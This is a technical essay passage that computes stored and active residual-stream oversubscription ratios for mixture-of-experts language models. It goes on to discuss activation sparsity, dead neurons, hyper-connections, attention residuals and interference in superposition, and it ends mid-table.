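Mixtral has 32 layers of width 4,096. The 32 heads in each layer have size 128, so together they write one full width. Each expert has 14,336 neurons, or 3.5 times the width of the stream. This gives:

- stored ratio: 32 × (1 + 8 × 3.5) = 928;
- active ratio: 32 × (1 + 2 × 3.5) = 256.

With a single expert per layer, Mixtral would have the shape of Llama 3 8B and a ratio of 144.

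The stored ratio is the number of directions the weights can write along, divided by d_model. It matters for cataloguing a model's neurons and for later layers, whose reading directions are fixed and have to work whichever experts wrote to the stream. The active ratio includes only the directions the model may write along for one token, so it describes a single residual stream better.

Over a longer text, a model uses far more neurons than it does for one token, because the router chooses experts separately for each token in each layer. Mixtral has 28 possible pairs of experts per layer. Jiang and colleagues expected some experts to specialise in certain subjects, but found nearly the same distribution of experts for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy. But in layer 15, 62% of neighbouring tokens in the scientific papers shared at least one expert, compared with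 the 46% expected by chance.

Mixtral has 47 billion parameters in total and uses 13 billion per token, a factor of 3.6. Its two ratios differ by the same factor. It scored slightly higher than Llama 2 70B on MMLU (70.6% to 69.9%) and matched or beat it on most other tests. Llama 2 70B's ratio of 360 lies between Mixtral's 256 and 928, so the comparison provides no evidence about which of the two ratios matters more for quality.

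### DeepSeek-V3 and its dense layers

DeepSeek (2024) divided the neurons of DeepSeek-V3 much more finely. Each expert layer has 256 routed experts of 2,048 neurons each, and the router picks eight of them for each token. A shared expert of the same size runs for every token. The router adds a bias to each expert's score, and training lowers this bias for overloaded experts and raises it for idle ones. The bias affects only which experts run, since the weights on their outputs come from the original scores.

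The model has 61 layers of width 7,168, but the first three have a single ordinary MLP instead of experts. DeepSeek's report does not give the width of these dense layers. The code file *configuration kimi vl*, which includes DeepSeek-V3's default settings, gives it as 18,432 neurons. That is exactly nine times 2,048, so a token activates the same number of neurons in every layer of the model:

| | Dense layers | Expert layers |
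|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 3 | 58 |
| Head output width | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Neurons stored per layer | 18,432 | 526,336 |
| Neurons active per layer | 18,432 | 18,432 |

The active ratio is 61 × (16,384 + 18,432) / 7,168, or about 296. For the stored ratio the two kinds of layer need separate terms:

(61 × 16,384 + 3 × 18,432 + 58 × 526,336) / 7,168 = 4,406

Treating all 61 layers as expert layers would give 4,619, about 5% too high. The sizes used here also reproduce the model's published total of 671 billion parameters. They exclude a module that predicts a second token ahead during training, because the model can run without it.

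Attention heads account for 47% of DeepSeek-V3's active ratio but only 3% of its stored ratio. All 128 heads run for every token, so making the experts sparser cannot reduce the active ratio below 139, the amount the heads contribute.

In DeepSeek's own tests, the base model scored 87.1 on MMLU and Llama 3.1 405B scored 84.4. The Llama model's ratio is 535.5. The DeepSeek model's active ratio is a little over half of that, and its stored ratio is eight times that.

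### How far the two ratios have moved apart

Open-weight models released since DeepSeek-V3 mostly follow the same plan, with different numbers. In the table, shared experts count as both stored and active.

| Model | Year | Layers (of which dense) | d_model | Experts run | Neurons per expert | Active ratio | Stored ratio | Stored / active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 32 (0) | 4,096 | 2 of 8 | 14,336 | 256 | 928 | 3.6 |
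| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 61 (3) | 7,168 | 9 of 257 | 2,048 | 296 | 4,406 | 14.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 61 (1) | 7,168 | 9 of 385 | 2,048 | 227 | 6,672 | 29.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 36 (0) | 2,880 | 4 of 128 | 2,880 | 195 | 4,659 | 23.9 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 78 (3) | 6,144 | 9 of 257 | 2,048 | 439 | 6,639 | 15.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 93 (1) | 7,168 | 18 of 898 | 3,072 | 874† | 35,571† | 40.7 |

(† Kimi K3's routed experts write to the stream through a narrower intermediate vector, so these two figures depend on how one counts.)

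Kimi K2 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and its expert and head counts are in a configuration file on Hugging Face. Its value heads and its one dense layer are the same sizes as DeepSeek-V3's. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives every figure needed for gpt-oss-120b except the number of neurons per expert. A value of 2,880 reproduces the card's count of 114.71 billion MLP parameters.

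GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 64 heads, according to its configuration on Hugging Face. A value size of 256 gives the official total of 744 billion parameters, while 128 would give about 740 billion. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* shows that GLM-5.2, a later version with the same layer sizes, starts with three dense layers. Each has 12,288 neurons, fewer than the 18,432 that run in an expert layer, so counting every layer as an expert layer, which works for DeepSeek-V3, would overstate GLM-5's active ratio by 3.

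From Mixtral to Kimi K3, the stored ratio grew 38-fold and the active ratio 3.4-fold. The gap between the two ratios has not widened steadily, since GLM-5's is about the same as DeepSeek-V3's. It also depends on model size. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, released with gpt-oss-120b, has 24 layers and 32 experts per layer. Its stored ratio of 802 is only about 6 times its active ratio of 130.

The stored and active ratios can move in opposite directions. Kimi K2 has 50% more experts than DeepSeek-V3 but half as many attention heads, so its stored ratio is 51% higher and its active ratio is 24% lower. Every model in the table except Kimi K3 has an active ratio below GPT-3's 480, even though these models store up to 17 times as many neurons relative to their width as GPT-3 does.

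### Kimi K3's latent experts

The model card Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 896 routed experts per layer, of which 16 run for each token, and two shared experts. The attention layers have 96 heads of size 128, according to Hugging Face's *kimi k3*, and the one dense layer has 33,792 neurons, according to SemiAnalysis. These numbers give the ratios in the table, but the routed experts do not write directly to the stream. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GC-MoE K3*, set out what the layer computes:

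1. The router reads the full stream of 7,168 numbers and picks 16 experts.
2. A matrix compresses the stream to 3,584 numbers, the latent vector.
3. Each chosen expert reads the latent vector and produces an output of 3,584 numbers.
4. The layer adds up the 16 outputs, using the router's weights, and normalises the sum.
5. One more matrix, common to all the routed experts, expands the sum to 7,168 numbers.
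6. The layer adds the output of the two shared experts, which read and write at full width.

Each routed neuron still has one fixed direction in the stream, which is its direction in the latent space after the expansion in step 5. Counting neurons this way gives a stored ratio of 35,571 and an active ratio of 874. However, all 2.75 million routed neurons in a layer write within the same subspace of at most 3,584 dimensions, half the width of the stream.

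The routed experts can instead be counted by the length of their summed output, just as a head is counted by the length of its result vector. This gives 3,584 per layer, however many experts there are, so Kimi K3's ratio is 289 for both the stored and active versions. The neuron count is more useful for studying individual neurons, but 289 is closer to the original idea of a total width of outputs added to the stream.

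The latent design partly explains the very high neuron count. A neuron that reads and writes 3,584 numbers needs half as many weights as one that reads and writes 7,168. As *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains, designers can use the saving to double both the number of experts and the number run per token, without changing the experts' total parameters, computation or communication between chips. With ordinary experts and the same totals, Kimi K3 would have 448 routed experts with eight chosen, for a stored ratio of about 17,900 and an active ratio of 558. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 also uses latent experts, as does Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

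Kimi K3 also departs from plain addition to a single stream. It groups its 93 layers into eight blocks. Before each attention or MLP layer, it forms a weighted mixture of the input embedding, the summaries of the finished blocks and the running sum of the current block. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) counts at most nine vectors in this mixture for the deepest layers. A late layer can therefore give little weight to an irrelevant block, and layer outputs do not all have to share one vector of 7,168 numbers. Dividing by 7,168 probably overstates Kimi K3's oversubscription.

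Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026. Raschka reports that the main change to its attention is that each token in 24 layers now attends to at most 2,048 selected positions. Neither ratio depends on which tokens a head attends to.

### How many neurons are active in a dense model

A dense model's configuration gives only one ratio, since every neuron runs for every token. But many activations are zero or close to it, and a neuron with zero activation adds nothing to the residual stream. Finding the share of neurons that add something requires measuring activations on actual text.

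The measurement is easy for models that use ReLU, which returns zero for every negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged. It is harder for models that use SiLU (the Swish function in Llama's gated MLPs), because its output for a negative input is small but almost never exactly zero. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports how often the activation function returned exactly zero in versions of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) used a looser criterion for Llama 2, based on the sign of the input to SiLU.

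| Model | Function | A neuron counts as active if | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model | ReLU | the function's output is not exactly zero | 5.2% |
| 1.5B model, trained with SiLU, then fine-tuned with ReLU | ReLU | the function's output is not exactly zero | 20.1% |
| 1.5B model | SiLU | the function's output is not exactly zero | 99.9998% |
| Llama 2 | SiLU | the gate's input is positive | about 30% |

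The jump from 5.2% to almost 100% mostly reflects the criterion, and it doesn't come with a large difference in quality. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) trained ReLU and SiLU versions of another 1.5-billion-parameter model and found the same loss for both, with slightly higher task accuracy for SiLU. Adding a penalty on large activations made the ReLU version much sparser still, with about 108 nonzero neurons per layer.

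The sign criterion for Llama 2 is convenient but crude. A neuron with an input of −1 has a SiLU output of about −0.27, and one with an input of 0.1 has an output of about 0.05. The criterion counts the first as inactive and the second as active, although the first output is about five times larger in magnitude. It also leaves out the up reading, which multiplies the gate value and can make a weakly gated neuron write a large amount to the residual stream.

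Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, chose the threshold by its effect on the model's performance. Their rule keeps a layer's activations, largest first, until they make up a fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. If five neurons have activations of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 10, the rule keeps two neurons with p = 0.8 and three with p = 0.9. They then looked for the largest share of zeros at which a model retained at least 99% of its original performance, which they call its critical sparsity.

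The experiments covered Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen 2.5. The models tolerated more zeros in the neurons' final activations than in the gate values, the up readings or the MLP's input. Larger models generally tolerated more zeros than smaller ones, and the tolerable share varied considerably between tasks. These results are better evidence than a count of small values, because they show whether the model works without the neurons. But they depend on the choice of tasks and on the 99% cutoff. The rule also ignores the length of each neuron's writing direction, so it may underestimate how much a neuron with a small activation and a long direction adds to the stream.

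Counting only active neurons can lower the ratio considerably. Llama 3 8B has a ratio of 144, with heads contributing 32 and neurons 112. If a ReLU model with the same shape had 5.2% of its neurons active for a token, neurons would contribute only about 6, and the active ratio would be 38. With 30% active, it would be about 66. In both cases, heads would make up a much larger share of the total than they do when every neuron is counted.

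*Mixture-of-Channels* reports a similar pattern of activations inside experts too. The active ratios of DeepSeek-V3 and the other mixture-of-experts models therefore include many neurons that run but add very little, so they are upper limits on how many directions each model appreciably writes along.

### Neurons that almost never fire

Some neurons are inactive on almost every token. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large, varied collection of text. Larger models had more of these dead neurons. Many of the remaining neurons in the early layers responded only to particular tokens or short token sequences.

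OPT's layers have the conventional four neurons for each dimension of the stream. On ordinary text, a layer in which 70% of the neurons are dead can therefore write along at most 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 directions per dimension, compared with the stored ratio of 5.

A neuron that is silent throughout a sample may not be dead, since it might respond to something rare that the sample lacks. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) started from neurons that stayed at zero for all 8,192 tokens of a batch. Such neurons can in principle become active again, but the paper found that after 50,000 of a million training steps, the model had effectively dropped its unused neurons and further training would not bring them into use.

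Smooth functions have no exact zeros, so Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, used two thresholds to identify dead neurons. They ran the finished models on text and calculated the updates that Muon, a recent training algorithm, would have made to the weights. They called a neuron dead if its typical activation was less than 5% of the layer's median and, for both the gate and the up weights, the squared size of its update was less than 1% of the average.

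By these criteria, Rnj-1, a dense model with 8.3 billion parameters and a GELU gate, has 5,633 dead neurons out of 524,288, or 1.1%. Most are in the early layers, and the share of dead neurons stays below 0.1% after the tenth layer. Almost the same neurons were dead on web text, code and mathematics, so they are unlikely to specialize in one kind of text. In Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model, 28.6% of the 8,192 neurons in the dense first layer were dead, but Dewulf and colleagues found no dead neurons in its small experts.

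They attribute the difference to the shape of the MLP. When a layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, Muon can give some neurons much smaller updates than others, and a neuron that learns little at first may keep receiving small updates. When an expert has fewer neurons than the stream has dimensions, its neurons receive updates of nearly equal size. The Aurora algorithm evens out the updates in wide layers too, and its advantage over Muon grew as the MLP expansion ratio increased.

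Dewulf and colleagues call the results for published models preliminary, because they had no access to the original training data and could not follow the neurons through training. Removing all of Rnj-1's dead neurons would lower its ratio by only about 1%, much less than the correction for OPT's early layers.

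## Widening the residual stream: hyper-connections and DeepSeek-V4

Every ratio so far divides by d_model, which in an ordinary transformer is both the width of the residual stream and the width at which the layers compute. Widening the stream therefore requires widening every attention and MLP matrix. Hyper-connections separate the two widths by keeping several parallel streams for each token, usually four, while each layer still works on a vector of d_model numbers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model with four streams of 7,168 numbers, carries 28,672 numbers per token from layer to layer.

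### One update, step by step

The design comes from ByteDance, where Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, proposed it as a replacement for plain addition to the stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its model, writes the n streams as the rows of a matrix X with n rows and d columns, where d is d_model. Each attention layer and each MLP layer then changes X to

X' = BX + C · F(AX)

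F is the ordinary layer. A is a row of n numbers, C is a column of n numbers, and B is a table of n × n numbers. The streams start as n copies of the token's embedding, and each update works as follows:

1. Reading: the layer adds up the streams, using the weights in A, to get a single vector of d numbers.
2. Computing: F turns this vector into an output of d numbers, exactly as in an ordinary transformer.
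3. Mixing: each stream becomes a weighted sum of all the old streams, using the weights in one row of B.
4. Writing: each stream receives its own multiple of the layer's output, using the weights in C.

In an example with two streams, one coordinate is 4 in the first stream and 1 in the second. With A = (0.8, 0.2), the layer's input for that coordinate is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. B mixes the streams by keeping 90% of each and adding 10% of the other, which gives 3.7 and 1.3. If the layer outputs 2, C = (1, 0.5) adds 2 to the first stream and 1 to the second, giving 5.7 and 2.3. After the last layer, Zhu and colleagues' model sums the streams and unembeds the result as usual.

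The weights in A, B and C are partly learned constants and partly functions of the current streams, so they differ from token to token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 4 + 16 + 4 = 24 of them per update and computes each from all 28,672 numbers in the streams. This takes 688,128 parameters for each attention or MLP layer, or 84 million in total, about 0.2% of the 49 billion parameters the model uses per token.

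### What the manifold constraint adds

With hyper-connections, a layer's output passes through a series of mixing matrices instead of staying in the stream unchanged, and the product of many matrices can grow or shrink out of control. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a model with 27 billion parameters. The model's loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps, and the product of its mixing matrices could amplify a signal up to 3,000 times.

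Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which DeepSeek-V4 uses, require B to be doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and every row and column adds up to one. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing cannot amplify them. A product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this holds at any depth. The matrix in the example above is doubly stochastic, and the total is 5 before and after mixing.

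In an mHC model, mixing preserves the sum of the four streams, so the sum changes only when a layer adds a multiple of its output. The sum is therefore an ordinary residual stream, and the remaining three-quarters of the dimensions hold the differences between streams.

The model computes B by exponentiating a table of raw scores and then rescaling its columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result is only approximately doubly stochastic. *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) instead builds B as a weighted average of permutation matrices, which makes it exactly doubly stochastic. mHC also limits the reading weights to between 0 and 1, so a layer cannot subtract one stream from another when it reads. The writing weights lie between 0 and 2.

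The extra streams add little arithmetic but a lot of data movement. Xie and colleagues calculate that an ordinary residual connection moves 3 × d numbers to and from memory for each attention or MLP layer, while four hyper-connected streams move about 34 × d. They kept the increase in training time to 6.7% with specially written code.

### Two denominators

Each layer still receives a single vector of d numbers when the stream is widened this way. Its output is also a vector of d numbers, which the model adds to each of the four streams, scaled by one coefficient per stream. Later mixing changes those coefficients. When another layer reads the streams, its four reading weights combine with the four coefficients to give a single number, which scales the earlier output. In an ordinary transformer, this number is always 1. With four streams, a layer can scale some earlier outputs up and others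 down, but it receives only their sum.

The oversubscription ratio can therefore divide the writers' total by either d, the width of the vector that one layer reads, or n × d, the width of everything passed from one layer to the next for each token.

The same two widths limit the rank of the virtual weights. Between any two layers, the rank is still at most d, which is 7,168 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On a given token, the combined virtual weights from all layers before a cut to all layers after it can reach rank n × d, or 28,672.

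### DeepSeek-V4-Pro in full

*DeepSeek-V4* gives the whole configuration. The model has 61 layers of width 7,168, and every layer has 128 attention heads of size 512, one shared expert and 384 routed experts. Each expert has 3,072 neurons, and six routed experts run for each token. In the first three layers a fixed rule based on the token chooses the experts, but the number that run is the same. For one layer:

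- the heads' results have a total width of 128 × 512 = 65,536, or 9.14 times d_model;
- the 385 experts store 1,182,720 neurons, or 165 times d_model;
- the seven experts that run have 21,504 neurons, exactly 3 times d_model.

Multiplying by 61 layers gives a stored ratio of 61 × (9.14 + 165), or about 10,600, and an active ratio of 61 × (9.14 + 3), or about 741.

The head output width is far past the point at which Wies and colleagues argue that extra heads waste parameters. But before the heads' results reach the stream, the model splits the 128 heads into 16 groups of eight and compresses each group's 4,096 numbers to 1,024 with a separate matrix. Another matrix maps the combined 16,384 numbers to the 7,168 dimensions of the layer's output. Using a direct output matrix instead would add 285 million weights per layer, or about 17 billion across the model, a third of the number it uses per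 token.

Counting attention after this compression reduces its contribution from 9.14 widths per layer to 2.29, and the active ratio falls to 61 × (2.29 + 3), or about 322. Dividing by the combined width of all four streams instead of the width of one gives 81. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 layers of width 4,096, with 64 attention heads of dimension 512 and a grouped projection that reduces their combined output to 8,192. It has 257 experts of 2,048 neurons each, and seven of those experts run.

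| What the figure counts | Divided by | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full head width and all stored neurons | d_model | 10,623 | 5,870 |
| Full head width and active neurons | d_model | 741 | 495 |
| Grouped attention output and active neurons | d_model | 322 | 237 |
| Grouped attention output and active neurons | 4 × d_model | 81 | 59 |

The stored figure is again useful mainly for cataloguing neurons. The 741 figure follows the definition exactly but overstates what attention can write. Eight heads produce 4,096 numbers that are compressed to 1,024, so many different combinations of head outputs produce the same write.

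The best figure for comparing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with earlier models is 322. DeepSeek-V3 has the same depth and width, and its heads also supply 16,384 numbers per layer to the final output matrix. Its active ratio is lower, at 296, only because it has fewer active neurons.

The figure of 81 is the ratio of what the layers write to what a token can carry. It lies between the ratios of GPT-2 small (60) and GPT-2 medium (120), although V4-Pro has 61 layers. However, no layer reads all four streams separately. The last layers receive a one-width vector containing a weighted sum of nearly 322 widths of writing, much as they would in an ordinary transformer.

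### Language models with more streams

If a shortage of width limits ordinary transformers, then adding streams at nearly constant compute should help, and it does. Zhu and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens each:

| Connections | Streams | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2.811 |
| Hyper-connections | 1 | 2.819 |
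| Hyper-connections | 2 | 2.802 |
| Hyper-connections | 4 | 2.781 |
| Hyper-connections | 8 | 2.778 |

With a single stream, the learned weights made the model slightly worse. Two and four streams improved it, and eight were barely better than four. In a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, four streams made training converge 1.8 times faster.

*xHC* (2026) attributes the lack of further gain beyond about four streams to the single output vector that each layer writes. Sixteen streams can hold sixteen different multiples of that vector, but they receive only one new vector per layer, so the additional streams become redundant. The compute required also rises steeply with the number of streams, n, because the model has to compute n² mixing weights from n × d numbers. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, going from 4 to 16 streams under mHC lowered the loss by only 0.006 and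 took 32% more training compute.

In the xHC design, each MLP layer supplies the residual streams with four vectors instead of one. The three extra vectors come from short convolutions over the layer's outputs for the current and preceding tokens, and each stream combines the four in its own proportions. To save compute, each layer reads all 16 streams but updates only four. In a model with 10 billion parameters, the loss was 2.029 with an ordinary stream, 2.004 with four mHC streams, 1.998 with 16 mHC streams and 1.983 with xHC.

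Most of that last step came from the convolutions, since adding them to 16 mHC streams had already brought the loss to 1.984. The convolutions also let the model combine neighbouring tokens in a new way, which might help with any number of streams. But their benefit grew as the number of streams went from 4 to 8 to 16, as one would expect if the streams had lacked distinct information to store.

In *GHC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the layers' access to the streams more directly. Grouped Hyper-Connections divide a layer's heads or neurons into eight groups. Each group reads its own mixture of the streams, and each stream adds up the groups' outputs with its own weights, so the layer can write different things to different streams without adding heads or neurons. The comparison model has ordinary hyper-connections without mixing between streams (B is the identity matrix). All the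 models have 430 million parameters and were trained on 50 billion tokens.

| Design | Streams | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 1 | 2.071 |
| Hyper-connections without mixing | 4 | 2.035 |
| Hyper-connections without mixing | 8 | 2.032 |
| Grouped Hyper-Connections | 4 | 2.016 |
| Grouped Hyper-Connections | 8 | 1.997 |

Doubling the streams from four to eight improved the loss by 0.003 without groups and by 0.020 with them. The wider state became useful once the layers could reach more of it. The grouped and ungrouped models have the same number of writers and the same total stream width, so every version of the oversubscription ratio is the same for both. Yet at eight streams, their losses differ by almost as much as those of the ordinary and four-stream models.

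*Hyperloop Transformers* (Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim, 2026) found smaller gains when comparing mHC with ordinary transformers at three sizes. mHC lowered perplexity from 14.65 to 14.55 at 240 million parameters, from 10.19 to 10.07 at 1 billion and from 8.60 to 8.57 at 2 billion. Training the smallest models on 100 billion tokens instead of 12.5 billion removed the advantage, with perplexities of 12.15 for the ordinary model and 12.16 for mHC. If a narrow stream had been limiting the ordinary model, more training should not have closed the gap so easily. This result comes from one small model, though, and *xHC* found a clear advantage for mHC at 18 billion parameters, with a loss of 1.776 compared with 1.799.

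### An image generator that needed more room

The clearest evidence for a width shortage comes from image generation. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into pictures by training on pictures with noise mixed in. Its network can predict either the clean picture or the "velocity", which is the clean picture minus the noise. Since the noisy input is known, either prediction can be converted into the other.

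*Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that process a picture in patches of 16 × 16 pixels, or 768 numbers per patch. It measures quality by FID, a distance between generated and real pictures (lower is better). Predicting the clean picture gave an FID of 10.2, while predicting velocity failed, with an FID of 139.8.

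The proposed explanation is that a network predicting velocity must carry the noise through the residual stream all the way to the output. Clean patches are highly regular, with 8 of 768 directions accounting for 90% of their variance, compared with 668 for velocity. A network that predicts the clean image can discard most of the noise early and use the stream for other things.

To test this, they gave both models four mHC streams and left the depth and the widths of the layers unchanged:

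| Data | Prediction target | FID, one stream | FID, four streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Clean picture | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| Pixels | Velocity | 139.8 | 25.4 |
| Features from a vision model | Clean picture | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Features from a vision model | Velocity | 16.6 | 4.0 |

This is a better test than comparing two language models because it varies how much width the task needs as well as how much the model has. On pixels, hyper-connections barely changed clean prediction but fixed velocity prediction. If they worked only by making training easier in general, we would expect them to help both targets.

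In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues kept a single stream and added a direct connection from the noisy input to the output, scaled by one learned number, so the stream no longer had to carry the noise. Velocity prediction then reached an FID of 9.99.

Width alone does not explain all the results. With four streams, assigning each one a quarter of the patch to read in and predict lowered FID from 25.4 to 13.3. The number and width of the streams did not change, so the improvement came from how the model used them. With further changes and 16 streams, FID fell to 8.1.

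How far this result applies to language models is also uncertain. A velocity model has to reproduce hundreds of unpredictable numbers at its output, while a language model only has to predict the next token and has no such noise to preserve. The result shows that a residual stream can be too narrow for its task and that adding streams can then help a great deal, but it does not show that the residual stream in GPT-3 or Llama is too narrow.

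### Other explanations for the gains

Extra streams help only if the model also learns how to use them. If every layer reads the plain average of the streams and writes the same output to each, without mixing, then streams that start as copies remain copies, and four hold no more information than one. Any experiment that adds useful width must therefore also add learned connections, and those connections, rather than the width, might produce the gain.

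Zhu and colleagues proposed hyper-connections mainly to balance two training problems, rather than to fix narrow streams. The usual practice of normalising each layer's input lets gradients reach the early layers easily, but deep layers tend to receive nearly identical inputs and contribute little. Normalising after each addition keeps the inputs of deep layers more distinct but weakens the gradients that reach early layers. In their hyper-connected models, the inputs of neighbouring layers were much less alike. That fits their explanation, but it would also happen if the layers simply had more room to keep different information separate.

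The result for one stream is more informative, because that model could learn how strongly to weight each layer's output but had no additional width. It did slightly worse than the ordinary model, so learned weights on a single stream are not enough to improve performance.

The reverse comparison keeps the width fixed and adds connections between parts of the stream. *Frac-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits an ordinary stream into several narrower ones instead of adding more streams. This kept part of the benefit of hyper-connections in models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Some of the gain therefore comes from better connections and doesn't require additional width.

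In Xie and colleagues' ablation of the original, unconstrained design, learning the mixing matrix B alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and learning A and C as well brought the total reduction to 0.027. Learning B gave most of the improvement in that design, but this result does not carry over to mHC. If the reads and writes are uniform and each row of B adds up to one, the streams again remain identical copies, and B has no effect. In the unconstrained design, B can also strengthen or weaken what earlier layers wrote, which may explain much of the 0.022 reduction.

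Li and colleagues report that models without mixing between streams perform about as well as mHC, and several recent language models have adopted this simpler version. The important part is therefore probably where each layer writes and what it reads.

Their grouped models support that view. With four streams, four groups are enough for a layer to write something different to each stream. Going from four groups to eight cannot make the layer's write any wider, but the loss still fell from 2.022 to 2.016. Smaller groups allow a more precise mixture for each set of heads or neurons.

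The added parameters explain only part of the improvement from mHC. In Zeitoun and colleagues' smallest model, mHC added 3 million parameters to 238 million, or 1.3%. By Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula, that should lower the loss by about 0.002, much less than the 0.007 that corresponds to the measured drop in perplexity. The added share is far smaller in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Attention residuals

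The team behind Moonshot AI's Kimi models developed attention residuals, which let layers draw selectively on earlier outputs without a fixed set of streams. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) summarises the motivation as dilution. An ordinary stream adds every layer's output with the same weight, so the sum grows with depth and each layer's share shrinks.

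In the full version, the model keeps the embedding and the output of every attention and MLP layer as separate vectors. Each layer has one learned query vector of d numbers. The layer takes the dot product of this query with a normalised copy of each stored vector, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and reads the weighted sum of the stored vectors. Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so the block version, which Kimi K3 uses, keeps only one sum for each block of layers. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) also uses the block version, with four transformer layers per block.

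Full attention residuals store each layer's output separately, so the outputs of different layers never overlap. Overlap remains only within the output of a single attention or MLP layer; a conventional MLP, for example, has four neurons for each dimension. If overlap between layers were the main problem, this design should clearly outperform four hyper-connected streams, which still hold dozens of layer outputs in 4 × d numbers.

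The results are mixed. In Li and colleagues' 430-million-parameter models, full attention residuals reached a loss of 2.032 and the block version 2.036, almost the same as hyper-connections with eight and four streams. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, found a larger difference:

| Model size | Ordinary stream | Four hyper-connected streams | Attention residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
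| 100 million | 3.031 | 2.999 | 2.970 |
| 350 million | 2.997 | 2.931 | 2.876 |
| 1 billion | 2.894 | 2.807 | 2.759 |

On a second collection of text, however, the billion-parameter model with attention residuals did worse than the ordinary transformer. Those runs initialized the queries randomly instead of at zero, which may have contributed. A version with a separate query for each part of the vector did well on both collections. Like Grouped Hyper-Connections, it lets different parts of a layer's input come from different mixtures.

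*Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which makes its comparison fairer than most. At 400 million parameters, perplexity was 12.73 with an ordinary stream, 12.23 with four mHC streams, 12.35 with full attention residuals and 12.12 with block attention residuals. The full version, which keeps every output separate, did worse than the block version, which keeps about eight sums. At 1.5 billion parameters, mHC and block attention residuals were practically tied at 9.25 and 9.26, compared with 9.48 for the ordinary stream.

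They also built Linear Depth Memory, which keeps the ordinary stream and adds a matrix that stores each layer's output under a learned key. After every layer, the model adjusts the matrix so that the keys recover the stored outputs as accurately as possible. With a matrix of 4 × d numbers, the same size as mHC's four streams, perplexity was 12.14, compared with 12.23 for mHC. Doubling the matrix to 8 × d lowered it to 12.08. The comparison with mHC is not exact, because this model also has its ordinary stream and a small table for updating the matrix. But changing how the model stored and retrieved earlier outputs helped at least as much as doubling the matrix.

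## Does a high ratio mean the residual stream is crowded?

The argument that a high ratio means a crowded stream needs three premises:

1. Every neuron, and every dimension of a head's result vector, carries a signal of its own.
2. These signals are in the stream at the same time.
3. Later layers have to recover them separately.

If all three conditions hold, signals that outnumber the dimensions by 60 to 1, as in GPT-2 small, or by 480 to 1, as in GPT-3, must interfere with each other. A configuration file doesn't show whether the conditions hold, because that depends on what the model learned in training.

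### What linear algebra guarantees

A stream with d dimensions cannot hold more than d arbitrary numbers in a form that linear reads can recover. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, quantifies the loss for N independent signals that vary equally around zero. Writing the signals into the stream and reading them all back amounts to multiplying by an N × N matrix of rank at most d, and the best such matrix recovers d / N of the variance. This limit is one divided by the oversubscription ratio, or 1.7% in GPT-2 small and 0.2% in GPT-3.

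The bound is certain, but it assumes that the signals vary independently. If 768 numbers determined all 46,080 outputs of GPT-2 small, linear reads could in principle recover them all. A trained model lies somewhere between that case and full independence.

### Estimating the interference

A rougher calculation estimates the noise when a layer reads one signal along that signal's own writing direction:

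1. Suppose that k signals of size 1 are active, each with a random sign and a random direction of length 1.
2. The read returns the wanted signal plus a fraction of every other signal. The fraction is the dot product of the two directions.
3. In d dimensions, the dot product of two random directions is typically about 1/√d, either positive or negative. For GPT-2 small that is 0.036.
4. The unwanted contributions partly cancel, so their total grows with √k instead of k. The noise is about √(k/d) times the signal.

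With all 46,080 outputs of GPT-2 small active, k/d equals the oversubscription ratio, and the noise is √60, or about 7.7 times the signal. For GPT-3 it is about 22 times. Keeping the noise low allows far fewer active signals:

| Noise relative to the signal | Active signals, GPT-2 small | Active signals, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 123 |
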